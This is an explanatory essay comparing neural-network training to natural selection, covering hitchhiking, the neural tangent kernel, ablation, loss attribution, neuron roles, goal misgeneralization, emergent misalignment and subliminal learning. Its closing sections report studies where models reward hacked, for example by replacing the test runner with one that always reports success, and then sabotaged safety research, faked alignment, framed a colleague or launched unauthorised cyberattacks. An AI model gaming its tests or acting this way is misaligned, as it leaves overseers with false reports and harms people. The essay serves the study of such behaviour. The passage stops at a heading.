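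The bonuses made the algorithm perform worse through hitchhiking. A string with a completed pair scored 32, counting its bonus, while a string with a single block scored 8. Copies of the higher-scoring string took over nearly the whole population within a few generations, often carrying along many 0s in the other half of the string. As these 0s spread, useful blocks that other strings already had in that half became rare or disappeared, and the algorithm had to find them again. Without the bonus, a completed pair scored only 16, so its advantage was smaller and hitchhiking did less harm.

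In a later paper, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, kept only the 8 points for each block and compared the genetic algorithm with three simpler methods. Each of these, known as hill climbers, works on one string at a time and changes single bits. The averages come from 200 runs:

| Method | Strings scored before finding the best one |
|---|---|
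| Genetic algorithm | 61,334 |
| Random-mutation hill climbing | 6,179 |
| Steepest-ascent hill climbing | never found within 256,000 |
| Next-ascent hill climbing | never found within 256,000 |

Random-mutation hill climbing flips one random bit and keeps the change unless the score falls. The other two climbers move to a new string only if the score rises. They soon get stuck, because a block adds nothing to the score until all eight of its bits are 1s, so most single flips leave the score unchanged. Mitchell and Forrest explain in *Fitness Landscapes* that the random-mutation climber succeeds because it can move between strings with equal scores.

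The genetic algorithm was about ten times slower than the best climber, at least partly because of hitchhiking. The climber also carries bits that contribute nothing, but it keeps changing them until they happen to complete a block. It also tests each change separately, so it cannot accept a change that lowers the score along with one that raises it. In the genetic algorithm, copying fills the population with the same useless bits, so fewer alternatives remain to try.

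Mitchell and colleagues also considered an ideal genetic algorithm that saves every useful block it finds and redraws all the other bits each time. By their formula, it would need to score only about 700 strings. No real program can work this way, because it would have to know the useful blocks in advance.

They reduced hitchhiking significantly in preliminary runs by putting 24 irrelevant bits between neighbouring blocks, using smaller rewards and enlarging the population to 2,000. The first two measures fit Maynard Smith and Haigh's model, because the extra bits give recombination more room to separate a hitchhiking bit from a useful block, and the smaller rewards slow the block's spread.

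Developers also select among whole systems when they train several versions of a network and release the one that scores best. Because the versions don't swap parts, all of the winner's traits are completely linked. If the best of ten versions happens to use a lot of semicolons, every released copy will too, even if the semicolons didn't contribute to its score. If the developers had trained ten more versions, the winner might have written differently.

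### When training adjusts one network

Within a single network, gradient descent has no counterpart to genetic linkage. It adjusts each parameter according to that parameter's own effect on the loss, so a parameter with no effect has a gradient of zero and does not change, however useful the parameters around it are. A trait can therefore only ride along if a parameter that affects the loss also affects something the loss does not measure.

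Suppose a network has a single weight, *w*, and two outputs. One output is *wx*, and training scores it by how close it comes to *x*. The other is 3*wx*, and training ignores it. The loss is half the squared error, ½(*wx* − *x*)², so the gradient for *w* is (*w* − 1)*x*². With *x* = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step moves *w* a tenth of the remaining distance to 1:

| Step | Weight *w* | Scored output *wx* | Unscored output 3*wx* |
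|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.95 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.98 |

The unscored output changes three times as much as the scored one, but it has no effect on how *w* changes. If it had been −3*wx* instead, *w* would have gone through the same values. If training had scored nothing, *w* would have stayed at 0. And if the unscored output had depended on a separate weight, that weight would not have changed.

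Suppose the developers later decide that the second output should be 0 and add half its squared error to the loss. With only one weight, they cannot get both outputs right. Training settles at *w* = 0.1, where the useful output has fallen to 0.1 and the unwanted one is still 0.3. But if the second output also depends on another weight, so that it equals 3*wx* + *vx*, training can keep *w* at 1 and move *v* to −3. The new weight acts like the modifier gene in the sheep blowfly, which changes one effect of a gene without changing the useful one.

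A trait that rides along with selection isn't selected for just because people find a use for it. Grzankowski and colleagues make a similar point about two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy because its makers adapted it for children by adding colours and moulds. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers designed it to displace water and seem not to have changed the formula to make it lubricate better. Similarly, if users like an output that training didn't score, that output isn't selected for until developers start training the network on it.

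### Lande's equation and the kernel

In biology, Lande's equation predicts how the averages of several traits change from one generation to the next:

Δ*z* = **G**β.

This is Lande and Arnold's *s* = **P**β with **P** replaced by **G**, the table of genetic variances and covariances. With two traits, the second changes by *G*₂₁β₁ + *G*₂₂β₂. If its own selection gradient, β₂, is zero, it still changes by *G*₂₁β₁.

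A similar equation describes the outputs of a network. Let *g*₁ and *g*₂ be the rates at which the loss rises with outputs 1 and 2. One step of gradient descent moves each parameter by

−η × (its effect on output 1 × *g*₁ + its effect on output 2 × *g*₂).

To find the change in output 2, one multiplies each parameter's movement by its effect on output 2 and adds up the results. For a small step, this gives approximately

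Δ*f*₂ = −η(*K*₂₁*g*₁ + *K*₂₂*g*₂),

or, for all the outputs together,

Δ*f* = −η**K***g*.

Machine-learning researchers call the table **K** the neural tangent kernel. Its entry *K*₂₁ is each parameter's effect on output 2 times its effect on output 1, summed over all the parameters.

If output 2 is unscored, *g*₂ is zero, but the output still changes by −η*K*₂₁*g*₁. In the example above, raising *w* by 1 raises the scored output by 1 and the unscored one by 3, so *K*₂₁ is 3. At the start *g*₁ is −1, so the unscored output changes by −0.1 × 3 × (−1) = 0.3, as in the table.

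Each off-diagonal entry of **K** connects two different outputs and acts like pleiotropy, in which one gene affects two traits. The entry can be nonzero only if at least one parameter affects both outputs. It can still be zero when the outputs share parameters, if the effects of parameters that move both outputs in the same direction cancel the effects of those that move them in opposite directions.

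This is an analogy between two equations, not evidence that training is natural selection. **G** describes how the members of a population differ genetically. If they were genetically identical, every entry would be zero and selection could change nothing. **K** describes how one network responds to changes in its own parameters, so it needs no population. Linkage can contribute to **G** but has no counterpart in **K**. **K** also usually changes during training, and its equation holds only for plain gradient descent. Many developers use modified versions.

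The outputs in the equation can also be one network's answers to different questions. Training on one question then changes the answers to others, which may help or harm. Erden and Faltings describe a harmful case, usually called catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on one task and then on another becomes much worse at the first. The network keeps both abilities if it trains on the two tasks together, or if developers mix old examples in with the new ones. The analogy with pleiotropy fits well here because, once the old examples are gone, the loss no longer measures the old answers, but they still depend on parameters that the new task is changing.

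### Idle parameters

A parameter that never affects the loss keeps its random initial value, so training does not select that value in any sense. If developers then choose that network over others and copy it, the value spreads with it as a passenger.

A parameter with a gradient of zero is not necessarily idle. In the example above, *w* has a gradient of zero once it reaches 1, because changing it in either direction would then increase the loss. A parameter that is idle early in training can also matter later, for instance if it carries a signal from a neuron that has not yet become active.

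Changing some parameters helps on some examples and hurts on others, with the effects cancelling out on average. Because each training step uses only a sample of the examples, training pushes such a parameter up at some steps and down at others. The parameter may move far from its starting value with no overall benefit, much as an allele's frequency can change through genetic drift.

Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. If the fraction is a thousandth, an idle weight of 0.4 falls to about 0.15 after 1,000 steps and 0.003 after 5,000. A useful weight shrinks too, but the updates that reduce the loss push it back up. In the example above, *w* would settle at about 0.99 instead of 1.

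Weight decay therefore pushes every weight slightly toward zero, and a weight stays large only if it reduces the training loss enough to offset that push. This removes idle weights but not the unmeasured effects of useful ones. For example, with *w* at 0.99, the unscored output is still 2.97.

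## Which components of a trained network were selected for?

Weight decay removes weights that do nothing, but the parameters, neurons and larger components that remain in a trained network can be there for different reasons. Most language models are transformers, which process text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a block of neurons called an MLP, which processes each token separately. A circuit is a group of components that carry out a task together.

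Researchers can test what information a component carries, whether the network uses that information, and how the component affected the loss during training. Only evidence about training can show that a component was selected for what it does.

### Information a network does not need

To find out whether a network represents the tense of a sentence, researchers train a small separate model, called a probe, to predict the tense from the network's internal values. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, those values contain information about tense, but the network may not use it.

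Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode a property that doesn't help with their task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks saw ordinary sentence pairs, and others saw only pairs with every main verb in the past tense, so tense could not help. In one type of network, a probe identified tense correctly 82.9% of the time after ordinary training and 82.8% after the restricted training. Guessing would have scored 50%.

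Much of this information came from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words when they enter the network, which had been trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, the probe's scores fell to 63.8% and 63.1%, so the two kinds of training still gave nearly the same result. The embeddings' original training may have selected for encoding tense, but the restricted task did not.

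In a simpler experiment, networks had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. The researchers inserted a *c* into half the strings at random. A probe could detect the *c* well above chance, although the *c* had nothing to do with the right answer. This is probably because a network processes every letter with the same parameters, so a *c* leaves a trace unless something removes it. Smaller networks retained less of this useless information.

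The same problem affects recent work on transformers. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) relied on interventions to identify the components that match nested brackets because, they note, networks trained on this task can carry information about the brackets without using it.

### What happens without a component

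The most common intervention is ablation, in which researchers disable a component and measure how the network's answers change, much as geneticists do when they knock out a gene. They may replace the component's output with zero or with its average over many inputs, and the choice can affect the result.

Ji and colleagues studied Pythia-1B, a language model whose developers released 154 checkpoints, or copies saved at different stages of training. It has 144 components: eight heads and one MLP in each of its 16 layers. To test whether a component affected the model's answers through a particular piece of information, such as how deeply the brackets were nested, they removed only the part of the component's output that carried this information. If removing it changed the answers much more than removing random parts of the same size, the model was using the information.

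A large effect from removing a component shows that it has a causal role now, but training may still be acting on a component whose removal has little effect. Suppose a network's answer is *a* × *b*, the right answer is 1, and both weights start at 0.01. With a learning rate of 0.1, each weight grows by about 10% per step at first. After 24 steps the answer is still only about 0.01, so setting either weight to zero would hardly change it. After 50 steps the answer is about 0.61. Training strengthened both weights from the start because each increase slightly lowered the loss.

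*Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (2024) describes a transformer that learned to fill in the missing entries of a table of numbers and improved suddenly partway through training. Before the improvement, its error on the missing entries was 0.2236, and the error stayed the same when the researchers made every attention head attend equally to all entries. When they transplanted the heads' attention weights from after the improvement into the earlier network, the error was 0.2246. Fully trained heads did not help until the rest of the network had changed, as with two mutations that help a microbe only when it has both.

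### Dividing up the fall in loss

To study the training process itself, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, introduced loss change allocation, which divides each change in the loss among the parameters. A parameter's share of one training step is

gradient × change in the parameter.

A parameter's share is negative if its movement lowered the loss, positive if its movement raised the loss, and zero if it did not move or its movement had no effect. Lan and colleagues calculate the gradient on the whole training set, although each step of training uses only a sample. A movement that lowers the loss on the sample but raises it on the whole set therefore counts as harmful.

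The shares have to add up to the actual change in the loss. The single weight *w* in the earlier example moves from 0 to 0.1 in its first step, and its gradient starts at −1, so its share would be −0.1. But the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.405, a change of −0.095, because the gradient shrinks as *w* moves. Lan and colleagues correct for this by averaging the gradients at the start, middle and end of the step, counting the middle one four times. Here the average is (−1 − 4 × 0.95 − 0.9)/6 = −0.95, so the share is −0.095. Without the correction, they would have overestimated the total fall in loss in their networks by 75% to more than 4,000%.

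Loss change allocation and ablation can give different figures for the same weights. In the network whose answer is 2*a* + *b*, training moves the weights from *a* = *b* = 0 to *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.2. If the loss is half the squared error, it falls from 0.5 to 0. The gradient for *a* is twice the gradient for *b*, and *a* also moves twice as far, so loss change allocation credits *a* with 0.4 of the fall and *b* with 0.1. In ablation, setting only *a* back to 0 in the finished network raises the loss to 0.32, and setting only *b* back to 0 raises it to 0.02. The two increases add up to 0.34 instead of 0.5 because the loss grows with the square of the error.

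Lan and colleagues applied their method to small networks that classify handwritten digits or small photographs. At an average step, only 50–58% of the parameters that had any effect helped. Most parameters helped about half the time, so no fixed group accounted for all the learning. A single step is therefore poor evidence of selection for anything, and selection has to be judged by the total over many steps.

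In the simplest digit network, about 20% of the parameters had no effect, mostly because they were connected to pixels that are blank in every image. Lan and colleagues did not use weight decay, so these weights kept their random starting values.

In one of the photograph networks, a ResNet, changes to the first and last layers raised the loss overall, while changes to every other layer lowered it. This held across ten runs. Training went better when the researchers froze the last layer at its random starting values. They suspected that momentum, which makes each update partly repeat earlier ones, was making this layer react too late. When they gave the last layer less momentum, changes to it lowered the loss, though changes to some of the other layers then lowered it less.

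Ablating the network's last layer would leave it unable to produce an answer. Yet the changes that training made to that layer hurt performance more than they helped. A component can therefore be essential even if its trained values were not selected for.

A large helpful share doesn't prove that a change was selected for either. A change is selected for only if the parameter moved because the movement lowered the loss. Momentum, weight decay or an unusual sample of examples could have moved it instead, and it would get the same credit. Researchers can check by calculating how much of the movement came from each source.

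### Credit for particular effects

Loss change allocation assigns credit to parameters, but selection for something concerns effects. In the earlier example, the weight *w* gets all the credit for the fall in loss, though it produces both a scored output and an unscored one. To find which effect lowered the loss, one can multiply the change in each output by the rate at which the loss changes with that output. The result is always zero for the unscored output, because the loss does not depend on it.

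Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, 2025) developed a successor to loss change allocation called POLCA. It splits the change in loss by training example, and by directions in which many parameters move together instead of by single parameters. They tested it on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers, looking for the skill of carrying a 1. They grouped the digits of the answers by when their loss fell. With the overall loss, at most 51% of the digits in any group involved a carry. That maximum rose to 79% with loss change allocation and 97% with POLCA.

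In a second transformer, trained on Wikipedia, some directions lowered the loss on one kind of phrase and raised it on a similar kind. The reductions were generally larger than the increases. The harm to the second kind of phrase seems to have ridden along with the benefit to the first, like the zebras' vulnerability to disease. Kangaslahti and colleagues have used the method only on small models so far, because it needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation.

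*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) mixes the parameters of two checkpoints to find which differences between them account for a change in the model's behaviour. This can show which changes produced a behaviour, but the behaviour was selected for only if it also lowered the loss or earned a reward.

How far a component's weights moved during training is easier to measure, but it is an imperfect sign of selection because idle weights can drift too. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that removing a unit had a larger effect when its weights had changed more during training. However, *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories* (2026) warns that the path of the parameters can hide the directions in which a network forms useful features. In its experiments on modular arithmetic, the gradients showed those directions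 more clearly.

Ji and colleagues measured how sensitive Pythia-1B's predictions were to small changes in each component's parameters. Changes in this sensitivity from one checkpoint to the next had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of ablating the component. Most of this correlation reflected a trend across the whole model, so it is weak evidence about any one component.

### Components that can replace one another

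If two components do the same job, removing either one may change nothing. Induction heads are an example. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model predict that the token that came next will do so again. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) studied a small transformer with many of them. When the researchers disabled the strongest, the weaker ones together made up for the loss, and accuracy stayed around 98%.

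The researchers then disabled all but one of the second layer's heads at a time, to test what each could do by itself. The heads with the strongest induction behaviour were the most useful. Larger language models also have backup heads, which take over a job when researchers remove the head that normally does it, so Ji and colleagues disabled components together as well as one at a time.

When either of two mutations is enough to make a microbe grow faster, the one that arises second is a passenger. Redundant attention heads need not be passengers, because gradient descent can strengthen several components at once. As long as some error remains, it adjusts every head whose adjustment would reduce that error, so all of them can be selected for doing the same job. But if one head has already removed the error, gradient descent no longer strengthens the others for that job. A backup head's ability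 to take over must then come from something else, such as a similar job it does on other text. Ablating the main head would have the same result in both cases, so researchers would need records from training to distinguish the two.

Developers often prune networks, removing parts to make them smaller and faster, but successful pruning does not show that a component was idle. *STAT* (2024) describes a method that removes heads whose outputs can be reconstructed from those of the other heads, then corrects the remaining weights to compensate. A head removed this way may have been doing useful work. A weight connected to a pixel that is always blank can also be pruned safely, but only because it never did anything.

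A component can also be important to the current network yet easy to replace. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* reports removing about 80% of the filters, which detect patterns in an image, from a network's most important layers. Further training brought the network's accuracy back to within four percentage points of the original.

### Components that lose their use

Some components matter for only part of training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined how a language model with 14 million parameters works out the meaning of ambiguous words. Removing one attention head hurt this ability early in training, while removing another hurt it later. Removing both hurt it more consistently throughout training.

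Removing an attention head sometimes improves a network's performance on a task. According to *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), this happens when the head interferes with useful ones. A head may also look redundant only because another head is suppressing it.

An improvement on one task doesn't show that training had stopped selecting for the head, because developers train language models on many kinds of text. A head that interferes with matching brackets could still help with another task, and the loss depends on both.

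The best-known examples of abandoned circuits come from grokking, in which a network gets its training examples right long before it suddenly begins to get new ones right. The usual explanation is that the network first memorises the examples while slowly building a general solution. Once the general solution gives the right answers, the memorising weights no longer reduce the loss enough to offset weight decay, so they shrink towards zero. Training selected for memorising at first, but an ablation at the end of training would reveal little trace of it.

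A circuit seems to need continuing support to stay on particular neurons. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) shuffled update sizes among the neurons at every step, so that no neuron consistently got large updates. A measure of how evenly the network's gradients were spread rose from 0.604 to 0.979, where 1 is perfectly even.

Developers can also make a component inactive on purpose. Some "unlearning" methods train a model to forget hazardous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested several of these methods on knowledge useful for cyberattacks, and most seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. If so, components that training strengthened because they held this knowledge can remain in the model without affecting its usual answers.

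Fine-tuning, a later round of training on a narrower task, has also been found to reuse functions that neurons already had after pretraining, the first and longest round. A neuron's new use does not explain why it first developed, just as digging nests does not explain why sea turtles' forelegs first developed. There can still be selection for the new use if fine-tuning adjusts the neuron to serve it better.

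### Neurons with several jobs

If one neuron does several unrelated jobs, training it for one of them may change the others. Many researchers thought neurons normally did several jobs. Anthropic (2023) cited a neuron in an image network that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that neurons were the wrong unit to study.

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread such examples. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts these two directions, or poles, separately. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata acknowledges that the figures depend on what counts as one job and on which responses are weak enough to ignore.

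Neurons often acquire related functions as they develop. Cammarata describes one that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". A neuron that detects "iy" will also respond to "diy", so that response could at first have been a side effect. But "do it yourself" does not contain "iy", so the neuron must have changed to respond to it, probably because this helped predict the text.

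Two other papers from 2026 also support studying single neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits made of neurons need no more components than circuits made of features extracted by a second network, which many researchers had used instead. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, set the weakest 92.2% of neuron outputs to zero on each pass through a model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one dominant group of uses, though some had several.

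inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this kind of test on 23 models, allowing the same rise in loss. The share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons. Larger models may therefore have less overlap between the neurons used for different tokens, while each prediction still depends on a great many of them. There is also a long way to go in understanding them. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, quoted in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), puts the share of a leading model's workings that researchers understand at less than 0.01%.

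Pleiotropy can be common even if most neurons have only one job. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that makes the name "John" more likely. It contributes to the answer both when a question is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Making "John" more likely is a single job, but a change to this neuron that improves one answer could also affect the other.

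Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that those neurons mostly represent related concepts. This suggests that when training changes a neuron for one purpose, the side effects will mostly be on related outputs. Unrelated outputs could still affect one another elsewhere in the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects concepts to be mixed in the residual stream, the shared channel through which the layers pass information, but not in the neurons.

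### Two verdicts on each component

The table applies the selected-effects and causal-role definitions of function to some of these examples. The selected-effects judgments depend on counting gradient descent as a kind of selection.

| Component | What is present | Current role | Training history | Selected-effects function | Causal-role function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight connected to a blank pixel | A random starting value | None | Never affected the loss | None | None |
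| Trace of the letter *c* | Information a probe can read | Probably none | Irrelevant to the right answers | None | Probably none |
| Weight *w* with two outputs | A trained value | Produces both outputs | Changed because of the scored output | Producing the scored output | Producing either output, depending on what one wants to explain |
| Strongest induction head | A working head | Predicts repeated text, but others can take over | Probably strengthened because it lowered the loss | Probably predicting repeated text | Predicting repeated text |
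| Last layer of the ResNet | Trained values | Essential to every answer | Its changes raised the loss overall | None for its trained values | Producing the answer |
| Memorising weights after grokking | Little or nothing | Little or none | Lowered the loss early on | Memorising at first, but lost later on Griffiths's account | None once they stop contributing |
| Neurons with hidden knowledge after unlearning | The knowledge, in most methods tested | Silent in usual answers | Probably strengthened in pretraining for holding it | Holding the knowledge, at least until unlearning | None in usual answers |
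| Neuron reused in fine-tuning | Its function from pretraining | Contributes to a new behaviour | Developed before the new behaviour | Its old use, and the new one if fine-tuning adjusted it for that | Contributing to the new behaviour |

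## Which behaviours of a trained model are passengers?

Even if training selected for every working neuron in a model, the model may still do things that training never scored. Many of these behaviours appear only in situations that did not occur during training, so it helps to talk about dispositions, meaning what the model would do if a situation arose. Moths, for example, were disposed to fly into candles before candles existed, and that disposition could spread as a passenger.

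### Shortcuts

Suppose developers train a network to recognise cows from photographs in which cows nearly always stand on grass and other animals rarely do. The network may learn to answer "cow" whenever it detects grass, which machine-learning researchers call a shortcut. This shortcut gives the right answer on nearly all the training photographs and so lowers the loss. Training therefore selects for it, and it is not a passenger, even though the developers didn't want it and it fails when a cow stands on a beach.

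Whether developers want a behaviour is a separate question from why training produced it. Developers can welcome a passenger, for instance if a model trained to follow instructions in English also began to follow them in French.

In the cow network, the passenger is the tendency to overlook cows on beaches. If no training photograph showed a cow on a beach, that tendency neither raised nor lowered the loss. It came with the grass detector, although a network could have had the detector without the tendency if, for example, it also detected horns.

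### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied a similar case in the video game CoinRun. In each level, a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent, the network controlling the character, earned points only for getting the coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end.

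The agent still picked up coins that happened to lie in its way. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to find out what the agent was responding to. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so it had learned to move right rather than to go to the wall. A second part of the system, the critic, estimates future reward during training. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin did not clearly change them.

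Training selected for getting the coin as an outcome, because an agent that reached the end of a level without a coin would have earned nothing. As for the cue, training selected for moving right, because that led to the coin. It is unlikely to have selected for heading towards the coin, since the agent barely did so. Moving right and getting the coin are steps in one causal chain, like the frog's detecting dark specks and getting fed. The passenger is the disposition to run past a coin that isn't at the end of the level, which did not reduce reward while every coin was there. Fodor's worry about traits that always occur together does not prevent an answer here, because researchers can move the coin.

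Researchers can also move the coin during training. When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents went after the coin far more often, and raising that share strengthened the effect. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Agents now lost points when they ran past a coin, so training selected against that behaviour, which had been a passenger.

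Slightly separating a goal from a feature that accompanies it does not always stop an agent from relying on that feature. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the agent kept using the corner as its guide until the region was quite large.

The reward also can't determine which of two equally predictive cues the agent learns to follow. In another maze, the target during training was always a yellow diagonal line. When given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well, so something about the network or the training method must have made colour easier to learn.

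### Harmful answers after training on code

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The models then sometimes said that humans should be enslaved, gave malicious advice or behaved deceptively when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

The fine-tuning scored only the code, so the hostile answers are good candidates for passengers. Harmless examples can have the same effect, so the harmfulness of the training examples may not fully explain it. In *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), training on answers that expressed unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, had this effect, but training on answers that expressed popular tastes did not.

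A leading explanation is that one internal feature affects both kinds of output. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified such a feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o. The feature activated most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters in the model's pretraining text. Artificially strengthening it made the original model misaligned.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Fine-tuning had strengthened features for sarcasm, deception, manipulation and the characters users ask a model to play to get round its safety training. Adjusting a single feature could make normal models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, or bring misaligned models nearly back to normal. Among a million web documents, those most closely connected with the features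 included recurring stories about villains and domination.

If this explanation is right, emergent misalignment is a case of pleiotropy. Fine-tuning strengthened the feature because the feature made the insecure code more likely, and the hostile answers were a side effect.

A model could in principle learn to write insecure code without changing in any other way, but this seems harder than changing more broadly. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026) summarises research in which the general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one and was less sensitive to disturbance. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compares different learning schedules on one narrow task and finds no strong run that behaved better elsewhere with a similar or lower training loss.

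These results suggest that training selected for the broad change over a narrow one. They don't show that it selected for the hostile answers, because a broad change that left those answers out would have had the same loss on the code.

### Preferences passed on through numbers

Cloud and colleagues described an even stranger case in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts a set-up in which researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats, and then have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They fine-tune a second model, the student, on these lists, which never mention cats. After this training, the student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal.

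Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student started as the same model, but not when their starting points were independent. They also proved a theorem that helps to explain why. For example, imagine a model with two weights, *a* and *b*, that both start at 0. Its liking for cats is *a*, and its number output is *a* + *b*. Training the teacher to like cats raises *a* to 1, so its number output also becomes 1. The student starts with both weights at 0 and learns only to match that number. Both weights affect the number equally, so both rise to 0.5. The student now has half the teacher's liking for cats, although nobody scored the student on liking cats.

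The kernel gives the general reason. When the two models start out the same, they share the kernel entry *K* that connects the preference with the numbers. A small training step that raises the teacher's preference by an amount proportional to *g* changes its numbers in proportion to *Kg*. Training the student to match that change shifts the student's preference in proportion to *K* × *Kg*, or *K*²*g*. A square is never negative, so the student's preference moves in the same direction as the teacher's or not at all. If the two models start differently, the student has its own entry, *K*′, and *K*² is replaced by *KK*′, which can be positive, negative or zero.

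This reasoning applies to small steps. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that a student update pointing even partly in the teacher's direction brings the student's parameters closer to the teacher's if the update is small enough.

A shared start turns out to help a great deal without being necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared versions of Pythia, a family of small language models. They counted how often a student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did:

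| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

In a second family, OLMo, the figure was 86% when both models were the same and 37–48% for the other pairs. Preferences also passed between the two families in 14% of runs. These results count against the claim in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that subliminal learning requires a shared starting point.

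Part of the signal is how often the teacher uses each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. 40–92% of the effect survived in Pythia, but only 5–36% survived in four OLMo models. In earlier experiments, shuffling the numbers largely destroyed the effect.

When the student learns only from lists of numbers, the preference is a passenger, because the loss depends only on the numbers. But if the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word, the loss also depends on the probabilities of animal names, even when the text contains no animals. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the loss, the effect dropped sharply, though it did not disappear when the teacher and student were the same model. So training on the teacher's probabilities had selected for much of the preference.

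### Misbehaviour after learning to cheat

Models can sometimes "reward hack", which means earning a reward without doing the task, for instance by making a program exit before the tests run. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that models that had learned to do this in its own coding environments went on to cooperate with malicious actors, sabotage safety research and pretend to share their developers' aims. Training selected for the cheating because it earned the reward, but nothing rewarded the other behaviours.

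Later experiments have had mixed results. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and gave it hints about how to cheat. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, reports consistent cheating but uneven misalignment. One model framed an innocent colleague in 71% of trials of one scenario, but its average misalignment across all the tests was only 14.8%, the highest of the runs listed.

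In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov found almost no wider misbehaviour. They trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on a more varied set of tasks without telling them how to cheat. The models found many tricks, such as replacing the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. But their scores on Anthropic's misalignment tests stayed around zero, apart from one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. Telling the models during training that cheating was evil did not produce misalignment either.

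Both models can become broadly misaligned, as they do when fine-tuned on insecure code. Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that their models learned a set of tricks rather than a general character. The mixed results suggest that cheating doesn't always lead to wider misbehaviour, and that whether it does depends on the model, the tasks and perhaps what the model already associates with cheating.

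Some harmful acts that follow such training may not be passengers. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, an Anthropic follow-up by Qi, Wright and colleagues, treats reward hacking as a plausible cause of unauthorised cyberattacks by a model called Hacker-Opus, because the version from which training started never carried out any. If a model attacks a computer to get a higher score, it may be using the disposition that training selected for in a new setting. Malicious advice that could not increase the model's reward is a better candidate for a passenger.

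### Inoculation prompting

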